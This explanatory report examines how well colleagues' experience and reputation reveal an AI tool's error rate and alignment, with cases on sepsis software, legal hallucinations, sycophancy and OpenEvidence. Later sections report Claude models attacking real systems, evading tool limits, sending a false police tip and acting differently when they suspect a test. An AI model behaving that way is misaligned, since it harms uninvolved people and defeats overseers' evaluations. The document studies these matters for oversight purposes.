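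Much of the gap between the two AUC figures came from how each group defined sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases using billing codes, and that these vary between hospitals. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician responded to it, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores generated after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that mattered less to patients.

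This difference could also have misled users. The original model used antibiotic orders as one input when calculating a patient's risk. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score may rise soon afterwards and appear to confirm her judgement. She could then tell colleagues that the alerts are usually right, even if she had usually suspected sepsis before they appeared.

However, there is little evidence that such conversations spread the model. It came with software hospitals already had, and hospitals rather than individual doctors chose to turn it on. Managers may have assumed that a product used in hundreds of hospitals had been thoroughly checked, but convenience and confidence in Epic could equally explain their decisions. The case is better evidence of misplaced trust in a developer's figures than of word of mouth. It also doesn't show how much the doctors and nurses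 who received the alerts trusted them.

The model's performance also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that independent tests produced AUCs from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83%. A recommendation from a hospital where the model worked well could therefore be accurate and still mislead a hospital with different patients.

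Epic released a second version in 2022 that used a different type of model, addressed earlier concerns about how the company had developed the first, and let hospitals adjust it using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions across 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 82% to 92%, compared with 65% to 84% for the original. False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. All four health systems had adjusted the new version to their own patients, so the study doesn't show how well it works without that adjustment.

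Correction has been slow even though a better version is available. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 healthcare organizations were using the new version, but more than 100 were still using the original. Some of these may have tested the original locally and found it adequate. Others may be locked in, since switching models takes work even when the evidence favours it.

### How often does this happen?

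A few well-known failures can't show how often colleagues' enthusiasm misleads doctors, because treatments that worked, such as tetracycline, had enthusiastic users too. Suppose enthusiasm helped to spread 100 treatments and ten proved useless. A researcher who looked only at those ten would find enthusiastic doctors behind every one, although following the enthusiasm would have been a mistake only 10% of the time. If enthusiasm had helped to spread only 20 treatments and ten were useless, the researcher would find the same ten failures, but following the enthusiasm would have been a mistake half the time.

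A more systematic approach is to count medical reversals, in which a randomized trial finds that an established practice is no better than an earlier or less intensive one. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) examined 3,017 trials published between 2003 and 2017, of which 1,644 tested established practices. After excluding 19 reversals that systematic reviews had contradicted, it counted 396, or 24% of the trials of established practices.

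*The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, a similar count in leading cancer journals from 2009 to 2018, found a lower rate of 13%, or 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices. Many reversals in both counts still lack firm confirmation. Systematic reviews supported 53% of those that Herrera-Perez and colleagues found, and the rest had inconclusive reviews or none.

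Neither figure is the share of all medical practices that don't work. Researchers may be more likely to test practices they already doubt, which would make the rate too high. They may never test practices that everyone trusts, so some mistakes would go uncounted. Journal editors also choose which trials to publish. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if guidelines recommended it or doctors used it outside research, even if it wasn't widespread.

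The method would also have missed the cases described here. The main transplant trials came out before 2003, and the evidence against CAD and the original Epic model came from observational studies, not randomized trials. Such a count can't include software that hospitals adopt without a trial, however badly it performs.

The counts don't show why doctors adopted each practice either. A reversed treatment might have spread through colleagues' praise, a drug company's marketing, a guideline or a plausible theory. To estimate how often praise spreads practices that don't work, researchers would have to choose a set of new practices before anyone knew whether they worked, record how each spread, and then test them all.

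## How much can colleagues' daily use reveal about an AI system's error rate?

The oncologists who recommended transplants and the radiologists who used CAD had plenty of experience with them, but that alone couldn't show how their patients would have done without them. Daily use of an AI assistant has similar limits. Colleagues soon learn whether it is convenient and makes obvious mistakes, but they learn much less about errors that are rare or hard to notice. A clinician can receive ten seriously wrong answers from an assistant in a year and honestly report that she has never noticed one.

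### What makes experience informative

Suppose the department also uses a program that types up dictated notes. It gets a word wrong in most notes, and the clinician sees the mistake on the screen a moment later. She knows the program caused it, and she has no reason to hide it from her colleagues. Within a week, everyone has a fair idea of how often the program makes mistakes.

The assistant that answers clinical questions is harder to judge. Its serious errors may be so rare that most users seldom encounter one. A clinician may be asking because she doesn't know the answer, so she may not recognise a wrong one. If a patient gets worse two weeks after receiving the wrong dose, the clinician may blame the illness. Even a clinician who traces the harm to the assistant may keep quiet about it.

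Economists call a product a credence good if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. Car repairs are often credence goods, because a driver whose car now runs well can't tell whether it needed the new part. *Contesting fake news* (2025) describes such goods as having "unobservable attributes that remain undetected even after consumption", and mentions health care and legal advice among the areas that have renewed economists' interest in them.

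An AI assistant is partly a credence good, meaning that users can't fully judge its quality even after using it. A clinician can tell how easy it is to use, but not whether an answer she didn't check was correct. She may also be unable to check the bill. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) applies the idea to companies that charge for language models by the amount of text processed, which customers can't easily verify. It points out that smaller providers have less reputation to lose by overcharging. But concern for its reputation restrains a company only if customers are likely to discover the overcharging.

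### Thirty users and a rare error

Suppose all 30 clinicians use the assistant for a year and ask it 2,000 questions each, or about eight per working day. One answer in 1,000 contains a serious error, and clinicians notice a tenth of these errors. (The tenth is an assumption for illustration, not a measured figure.) Each clinician then receives two serious errors a year and notices 0.2 on average. If errors occur independently, the chance that she notices none is

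e^(−0.2) = 82%,

so about 25 of the 30 can honestly say that they have never seen a serious error.

Now suppose the assistant makes serious errors five times as often, in one of every 200 answers. Each clinician receives ten serious errors a year and notices one on average. The chance of noticing none is e^(−1), or 37%, so about 11 clinicians still have nothing to report.

| Over one year | One serious error per 1,000 answers | One serious error per 200 answers |
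|---|---|---|
| Serious errors in the department | 60 | 300 |
| Errors that clinicians notice | 6 | 30 |
| Clinicians who notice none | 25 | 11 |
| Clinicians who notice at most one | 29 | 22 |

If clinicians reported every error they noticed to one person, that person would receive about six reports for the better assistant and 30 for the worse one, and chance would rarely make the two look alike. Counting satisfied users makes the difference harder to see, because a clinician who has noticed one mistake in 2,000 answers may well still recommend the assistant. If only those who notice two or more mistakes become dissatisfied, 29 clinicians are satisfied with the better assistant and 22 with the worse one. A newcomer who asks three colleagues about the worse one has a 40% chance of hearing only praise.

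Most opinions also form well before the end of the first year. After one month, about 28 of the 30 clinicians would not yet have noticed a serious error with the worse assistant, compared with 29 or 30 with the better one.

Even if clinicians report every error they notice, the department can work out the true error rate only if it knows what share of errors they notice. Suppose the worse assistant writes so persuasively that clinicians notice only 2% of its errors. They would then report six errors a year, the same number as for the better assistant. To estimate the share, the department could ask a specialist to recheck a random sample of past answers.

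### What a graded test adds

Suppose the hospital instead gives the assistant 3,000 test questions, and experts check every answer. They should find about three serious errors if it is the better assistant and about 15 if it is the worse one. If the hospital rejects any assistant with eight or more, it will make the wrong decision less than 2% of the time in either case. At five minutes per answer, the checking takes 250 hours, or a little over eight hours for each of the 30 clinicians.

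Even if the experts find no errors, the true error rate may not be zero. With an error rate of *p*, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* answers without an error, the experts can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the "rule of three".

- With 20 correct answers, the rate could still be as high as about 15%.
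- With 300, it could be as high as 1%.
- With 3,000, it could be as high as 0.1%, or one in 1,000.

A clinician who notices one in ten errors learns about as much from 2,000 answers in daily use as from 200 that she checks thoroughly. If she notices no errors all year, she can rule out only rates above about 1.5%, which is three times the worse assistant's rate.

Together, though, the 30 clinicians receive 60,000 answers, which are about as informative as 6,000 checked ones. Their experience could therefore be more informative than the test, if someone collected all of it and knew what share of errors the clinicians noticed. It would also concern real patients, whereas test questions may be tidier than the ones clinicians ask. A test can miss faults that appear only under particular conditions.

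### Many users, one model

These calculations assume that clinicians' errors are independent of one another. But colleagues who use the same AI model tend to get the same wrong answers. Suppose two unrelated reference sources are each right 95% of the time, and that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer one time in ten. If they agree, the chance that they are right is above 99.9%. If two clinicians instead put the same question to one model that always answers it the same way, the chance stays at 95%.

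Real models vary their answers somewhat, so agreement between users may be weak evidence that the answers are correct. It is weaker still if an error comes from something the model learned in training, because the error will then probably recur whoever asks. Products with different brand names can also run on the same model, so a clinician who compares two of them may not be getting a second opinion.

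Shared faults also make reports more uneven. If the assistant always gets the dose of one drug wrong, clinicians who often prescribe that drug may receive the error dozens of times, while the rest never do. Thirty users might be satisfied only because their department doesn't use the drug. But once someone finds such a fault, a single warning can protect everyone.

Updates also make old experience less relevant. If the company changes the model every three months, a clinician's experience of any one version covers at most 500 answers. Even if the assistant made one serious error per 200 answers, about 23 of the 30 clinicians would notice no serious errors before the next update. A colleague who says the assistant has been reliable for two years may mostly be describing versions that are no longer available.

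### Developers who felt faster

In early 2025, experienced software developers misjudged whether AI saved them time, which should be easier to judge than whether its answers are right. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in software projects they had worked on for years. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

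Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had reduced it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts 38%.

A developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it. Asking colleagues wouldn't have helped much, because they tended to misjudge this in the same way, and pooling opinions can cancel out only errors that differ from person to person.

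Newer tools have since replaced the ones those figures describe. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time and the new ones 4% less. Both results are uncertain, with confidence intervals running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones. If the change was real, a developer could have correctly warned colleagues in spring 2025 that AI was slowing her down, and her warning would have been out of date within a year.

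METR considers the second experiment's data unreliable, mainly because AI had become so popular that, as in the transplant trials, it was hard to find people willing to go without. Some developers declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others. The missing tasks are likely to be those where AI helps most, so the true time savings may have been larger.

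More recent self-reported gains are much larger. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported a threefold increase in speed from AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was smaller, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked. METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least tenfold gains in value on two or more measures. It could see the work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and actual speed.

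Some risk assessments also cite users' impressions. A February 2026 risk report by the AI company Anthropic cited a survey of staff about their use of a model. METR (2026) reviewed part of the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and noted that its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

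### Lawyers and invented citations

Language models sometimes "hallucinate", or make up plausible but false information, such as a court decision that never happened. An invented court decision is one of the easiest AI errors to expose, because anyone can search for the decision and the opposing lawyer may gain from showing that it doesn't exist. The judge may then publish a ruling that describes the mistake.

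The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case in which lawyers used ChatGPT and cited nine nonexistent decisions. The programmer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the story would "inoculate" lawyers against similar mistakes. Two years later, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court cases involving AI-hallucinated material. In *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, Robert (2026) puts the total at 2,334 cases from dozens of countries as of 23 November 2026. Charlotin doesn't think that is very many, all things considered. But he explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that, with a few exceptions, the database includes only cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so it leaves out errors that nobody caught.

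*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) includes suspected and disputed incidents as well as confirmed ones. Matthew Lee, a barrister, knew of only two or three UK cases in February 2025 and expected better technology to solve the problem. By October 2026, the collection had 100 entries.

Lawyers could also buy AI legal research tools, which search a database of legal documents and base their answers on what they find. In 2023, the legal publisher LexisNexis advertised one with "hallucination-free" linked citations. That promise covered the links, not everything the tool might write about the cases. Varun Magesh and co-authors at Stanford then tested several leading legal research tools. Their results, published in 2025, showed hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

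The tools have changed since then, but the result shows that errors can be common enough to find with little checking. Even at a rate of 17%, a lawyer who carefully checked 20 answers would have had about a 98% chance of finding at least one hallucination. If users of such a tool thought it was almost always right, they probably hadn't checked many of its answers. At an error rate of one in 1,000, however, a lawyer could check 20 answers a week for months without finding a mistake.

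Some legal errors are also harder to notice than invented cases. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* describes real cases cited for points they don't support. A lawyer who only checks that the case exists, or skims it, may miss the problem. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a US appeals court, which said in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. So a fall in invented cases might mean that lawyers are making fewer errors, or that the remaining errors are harder to notice.

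Opponents don't always check, either. According to the ABA Journal, a Minneapolis court called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked the other side's citations, which turned out to be fictitious. Scientists can look up a reference as easily as lawyers can, but they have even less incentive to, because showing that it is fake doesn't win them a case. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, which conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

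### Have sanctions made lawyers more careful?

Courts have publicly punished many lawyers, yet the number of cases kept growing for years. In *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, Langham (2026) counted 11 US cases in Charlotin's database for 2023, 37 for 2024, 524 for 2025 and 668 for 2026 up to 27 July. Courts imposed fines in 97 of the 2025 cases and referred 59 to disciplinary authorities.

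*Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) argues that sanctions under Rule 11, which governs filings in US federal courts, have failed to deter lawyers from filing unchecked AI output. Individual fines in the cases Rodriguez reviewed ranged from $250 to $7,500, and lawyers have a financial incentive to skip the checks. But a rise in cases doesn't necessarily mean that lawyers have become less careful, because they have also been using AI more and judges may have become better at spotting its errors. If use grew faster than the number of cases, the average user may have become more careful.

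The worldwide count has recently fallen. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. The latest figures may rise as Charlotin finds more rulings. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. If that is right, fewer errors now reach lawyers, and the decline is weak evidence of how carefully they check.

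People who represent themselves in court offer a rough comparison with lawyers, because they can use many of the same tools and courts can fine them too, but they have no law licence to lose. If fear of professional discipline had made lawyers more careful, the lawyers' share of cases should have fallen. In Langham's figures it hardly changed, from 208 of 524 (40%) in 2025 to 256 of 668 (38%) in 2026 up to late July. This comparison could hide a real improvement if lawyers' use of AI grew faster than that of people representing themselves. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 361 US decisions involving a lawyer by 10 October, compared with 207 for all of 2025.

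Sanctions may still change the behaviour of lawyers who receive them. The legal writer Bryan Garner thinks someone who has paid such a penalty is unlikely to skip citation checks again. A warning without a penalty doesn't always have that effect. NYSBA's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* describes a case in which more than half of the fabricated citations reached the court after the side responsible knew about the problem.

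Charlotin's database can't show how many lawyers now check their citations, because a lawyer who catches a mistake before filing never appears in it. Researchers could learn how many errors the AI made, and how many of them the lawyers removed, by asking lawyers to save their AI drafts and comparing a random sample with the filed versions.

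## Can word of mouth show whether an AI system is aligned?

Alignment is partly about what an AI system would do in situations it hasn't yet encountered, and nobody can look that up the way a lawyer can look up a doubtful citation. Colleagues can report how a system behaves in everyday work, where someone usually reads its output. They have much less to report about rare situations, high stakes or work that nobody checks.

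Suppose the hospital wants to let the assistant adjust drug orders overnight without a doctor's approval. The clinicians think there is a 90% chance that it would do this as they intend and a 10% chance that it would hide its mistakes from the morning staff. If both kinds of assistant answer daytime questions equally well, they are equally likely to earn a favourable report. The odds that the assistant is aligned therefore stay at 9 to 1, however many such reports the clinicians hear.

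Everyday conduct is probably a better clue than that, since an assistant that would hide its mistakes at night might also cut corners by day. Suppose half of such assistants cut corners noticeably enough that users complain. If nobody has complained after months of use, the odds that the assistant is aligned double from 9 to 1 to 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%. More praise can't raise the odds further, because the only misaligned assistants left are those that behave well by day. More reports do eventually help with ordinary errors, because each new answer is another chance for an error to appear.

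Asking the system directly may not help either. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. During a test of hacking skills in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Such an attack reaches its victims through software they trust. When the researchers recreated the situation in simulations, the model frequently attacked even in cases where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. A user who asked such a model about the attack would have heard the right answer and could honestly have told colleagues so.

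### When users like the fault

The imagined assistant that endorses whatever diagnosis a clinician types in is what researchers call sycophantic, meaning it tells users what they want to hear. Word of mouth is a poor way to detect sycophancy because the users an assistant misleads this way tend to enjoy its agreement.

Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict with someone and read an AI's response. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. The researchers randomly assigned them to a sycophantic AI, which took their side, or to one that was less ready to agree. One of the analyses gives these differences, in points on the participants' rating scales:

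| What participants rated | Effect of sycophancy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.38 | 0.19 to 0.56 |
| Trust in the AI's performance | +0.29 | 0.13 to 0.46 |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +0.31 | 0.11 to 0.50 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.51 | 0.26 to 0.76 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.08 | 0.84 to 1.32 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.53 | −0.79 to −0.27 |

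Sycophancy raised the first four ratings about as much as a one-point difference in participants' general attitude to AI did. Participants whom the AI flattered were more sure of themselves and less willing to make peace, and they thought more highly of the AI.

If clinicians react in the same way, they will tend to overrate a sycophantic assistant for the same reason, so asking more of them won't correct the mistake. AI enthusiasts may be especially poor judges. In the experiment with imagined conflicts, sycophancy did more to convince participants that they were right if they already viewed AI favourably, and this result held after correction for multiple comparisons.

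However, the experiments measured ratings rather than what people told their friends, and they were about personal quarrels. Someone who was wrong in a quarrel may never find out, whereas a clinician whose mistaken diagnosis the assistant endorsed may discover the mistake when the patient returns.

### What OpenAI's testers noticed

The best case for informal judgement comes from an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in April 2025. The update flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this behaviour got past the company's checks.

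The planned tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who had talked with the model said it felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy, so the testers had no figure to support their unease. The company sided with the users and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

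OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, concluded by Sunday that something was wrong, and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. Users had been complaining that the model was fawning, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. It is unclear whether the complaints forced the reversal, which OpenAI attributes to two days of monitoring early use and "internal signals, including user feedback".

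Informal judgement did catch what the evaluations had missed, but users' approval had also helped to create the fault and to persuade OpenAI to release the update. The update had been trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and OpenAI thinks this probably made the model more agreeable.

The public may have objected to something the trial users had liked because flattery works best on the person receiving it. Someone who reads a friend's conversation, or compares several of their own, can see that the model praises everything. The expert testers also had an advantage over ordinary users because they knew the company's written standard for its models' behavior and were looking for departures from it.

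People like these can notice a fault that nobody has thought to measure. A test can then measure how common it is, and OpenAI said it would add sycophancy to its pre-release tests. But people could notice GPT-4o's flattery because it appeared in ordinary conversations, many times a day. If the model had misbehaved only when working unsupervised, neither the testers nor the public would have seen anything to make them uneasy.

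### Models that suspect a test

Evaluators can create a rare situation instead of waiting for one to arise. For example, they can build a fake company network, leave a password where the model will find it, and see what the model does. But the model may recognise the situation as a test and behave differently.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic's own audit looked for signs inside the model that it was treating a situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice, and found them in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But the forum writer cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the company gives little or no estimate of whether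 the model behaved better or worse as a result.

That missing figure could matter a great deal. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 10% of the cases it thinks are real but only 1% of those it thinks might be tests. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluations, evaluators will see the shortcut in

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% = 1.4% of cases.

The evaluators' figure will be about right if the model suspects a test as often in real use as it does during evaluation, but the rate in real use will be about seven times as high if the model never suspects a test there. So evaluators also need to know how often the model suspects a test when there isn't one.

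Some evaluators have said that their good results are hard to interpret. AISI found that two earlier models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, made no spontaneous attempts to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that they behaved well because they recognised the test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found no egregious misalignment in its preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments, according to a passage from Anthropic's documentation quoted by the forum writer Igor Ivanov. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators now need access to models' internal workings, partly because a model may suspect a test without writing this down.

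A model's suspicion that a situation is simulated can also make it behave worse. In AISI's simulations, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

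One advantage of everyday use over these tests is that the patients and questions are real. But a clinician asking about drug interactions gives a model few opportunities to do what the evaluators worry about.

### Who noticed when Claude misbehaved?

Several incidents in 2026 allow a rough check on who discovers AI misconduct. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

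Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when, on 18 July, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam.

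Anthropic had already disclosed four more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained access to outside organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet.

| Incident | Date | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered an outside system | January 2026 | Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR |
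| Three other Claude models entered the systems of three organisations | From April 2026 | Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and announced the incidents on 30 July |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false tip | 18 July 2026 | Anthropic told the police on 7 October |

The people affected didn't raise the alarm. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations in the July announcement, and neither had detected the activity, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The police heard about the false tip 81 days after Claude sent it. That delay includes any time Anthropic spent investigating and preparing to report the case, so it doesn't show how quickly the company noticed.

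*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that even Anthropic's own first search overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access, including the one from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This turned up the same four incidents and none of similar or greater severity. Using Claude to look for Claude's misconduct has a weakness, since the reviewer might share the blind spots of the model under review, but it did find all the known cases.

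Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. The 30 clinicians in the imagined department together ask 60,000 questions a year, so they would need 2,000 years to ask 120 million. The comparison is loose, because many of the transcripts gave Claude no opportunity to break into anything, and clinicians' questions would give it even fewer opportunities. But it explains how a department's praise for a model could be completely accurate and still provide no evidence about incidents like these.

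### Is the developer's reputation a better guide?

People who can't judge a model's alignment may ask who made it. The developer's record is some evidence, because a company that tests carefully and admits its mistakes is more likely to find a dangerous fault before its customers do.

A company that looks harder for misconduct will find more of it. Suppose two developers' models each misbehave ten times during testing. One developer finds and publishes eight cases, and the other two. A newspaper reader would probably conclude that the second company's model was safer. Fortune notes that OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in its models in September 2026. Readers can't tell from that number, or from the length of Anthropic's October report, which company's models are better aligned.

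Anthropic's reputation for safety is now disputed. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses it of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while racing to build AI that improves itself. According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the organisers' more specific charges are that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, in February dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

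Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses evidence other than word of mouth to argue that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. It lists as a limitation that models may suspect they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes.

The two documents don't directly contradict each other. A company could race its rivals recklessly while its current models behaved well, or release a misaligned model by mistake despite being cautious. Anthropic's potential investors and regulators have good reason to consider the charges in the statement, but the charges are much less useful to a clinician who wants to know whether Claude will hide its mistakes overnight.

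Anthropic also relies partly on a track record, since one of its four arguments against unknown misalignment is its experience with earlier models. This argument is reasonable if new models resemble old ones, but Anthropic acknowledges that models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A company's good reputation from last year's model has the same weakness.

### What a thousand signatures add

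More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories include Nobel laureates, Turing Award winners and Fields medallists. Most of the charges concern public events, and a mathematician or a psychologist who signs is unlikely to have private knowledge of Anthropic's models. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each of them had investigated the company separately, which would make it very strong.

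Statisticians have a formula for how much such opinions are worth. If *n* people make equally accurate estimates and any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*, their average is as accurate as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand people are worth about five, and so are a million. No one can say what the correlation is for the people who signed, but shared evidence pushes it up. The formula applies equally to praise, such as when a thousand doctors endorse an assistant because they have all read about the same test result.

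Disagreement on other subjects lowers the correlation between people's judgments. The statement's signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast as possible, so a single ideology can't easily explain their agreement. That makes the statement more persuasive than one from a thousand close allies. However, some signatories founded or run AI companies and may have commercial reasons to criticise Anthropic. The organisers' count also leaves out anyone who read the statement and decided not to sign, much as a count of satisfied users leaves out those who gave up.

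Signatures can be useful even if they add no evidence about the facts. Part of the dispute is about values, such as whether it is acceptable to race to build a technology in the hope of making it safer. Agreement among a thousand people judging the same facts is informative on that question. Public criticism by prominent people can also weaken a reputational cascade by making it easier for others to voice doubts they had kept to themselves.

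### Letting outsiders look

Evaluators with access to a company's records can see evidence that the public can't, but the terms of that access vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. It did neither, and they say that none of their conclusions changed during the publication review. Such a review can find gaps in Anthropic's reasoning but can't discover an incident that the report leaves out, so METR's agreement with the report would not add a second set of observations.

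METR had more information when it investigated the hacking incidents. Anthropic gave it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and let employees share confidential information. The arrangement was useful before METR published anything, because Anthropic came across the January incident while gathering the transcripts.

Both companies have since announced longer-term access for outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

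These evaluators can examine what a model did when no customer was watching, so they can provide evidence that another thousand satisfied users or signatures can't. But they aren't fully independent of one another. METR works with both companies, so a mistake in its methods could affect what people believe about both.

Most professionals will hear about outside experts' findings second-hand. A colleague may tell a doctor that "outside experts have checked Claude" without knowing that the experts reviewed only one section of a report, or that the report concerned a model the hospital no longer uses.

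## Did OpenEvidence spread among doctors faster than it was tested?

OpenEvidence is an AI tool that answers clinicians' questions by searching the medical literature and writing a response with citations, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Hundreds of thousands of US clinicians were already using it when the largest published comparisons of its answers came out in 2026, so it spread faster than outsiders tested it. That alone doesn't show that doctors' trust was misplaced. Tests have ranked it both above and below its rivals, and no one has shown that doctors ignored their own evidence when they adopted it.

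### From 355 users to 700,000

In October 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published the first large study of how clinicians use OpenEvidence, by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. If growth was steady, the number doubled every 11 or 12 weeks. Jena contrasted this with electronic health records, which spread slowly until the government regulated them.

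Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that the study's 952,008 verified clinicians, 556,200 of them physicians, asked about 271 million questions, an average of 285 each. Physicians who had graduated within the past ten years used OpenEvidence the most relative to their share of the workforce. Questions outside the clinician's own field made up at least 35% of the total in every specialty and as much as 88% in emergency medicine, where doctors see every kind of patient. Help is especially useful with such questions, but clinicians are also less likely to recognise a wrong answer to them.

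In *OpenEvidence*, a summary for Swiss doctors, Jeannot (2026) reports that about 90% of the tool's users return from one month to the next. A third of physicians' questions were about treatment and 14% were about diagnosis. Jeannot notes that most published evaluations of such tools have tested diagnosis or exam questions, so treatment questions, the most common use, are among the least tested.

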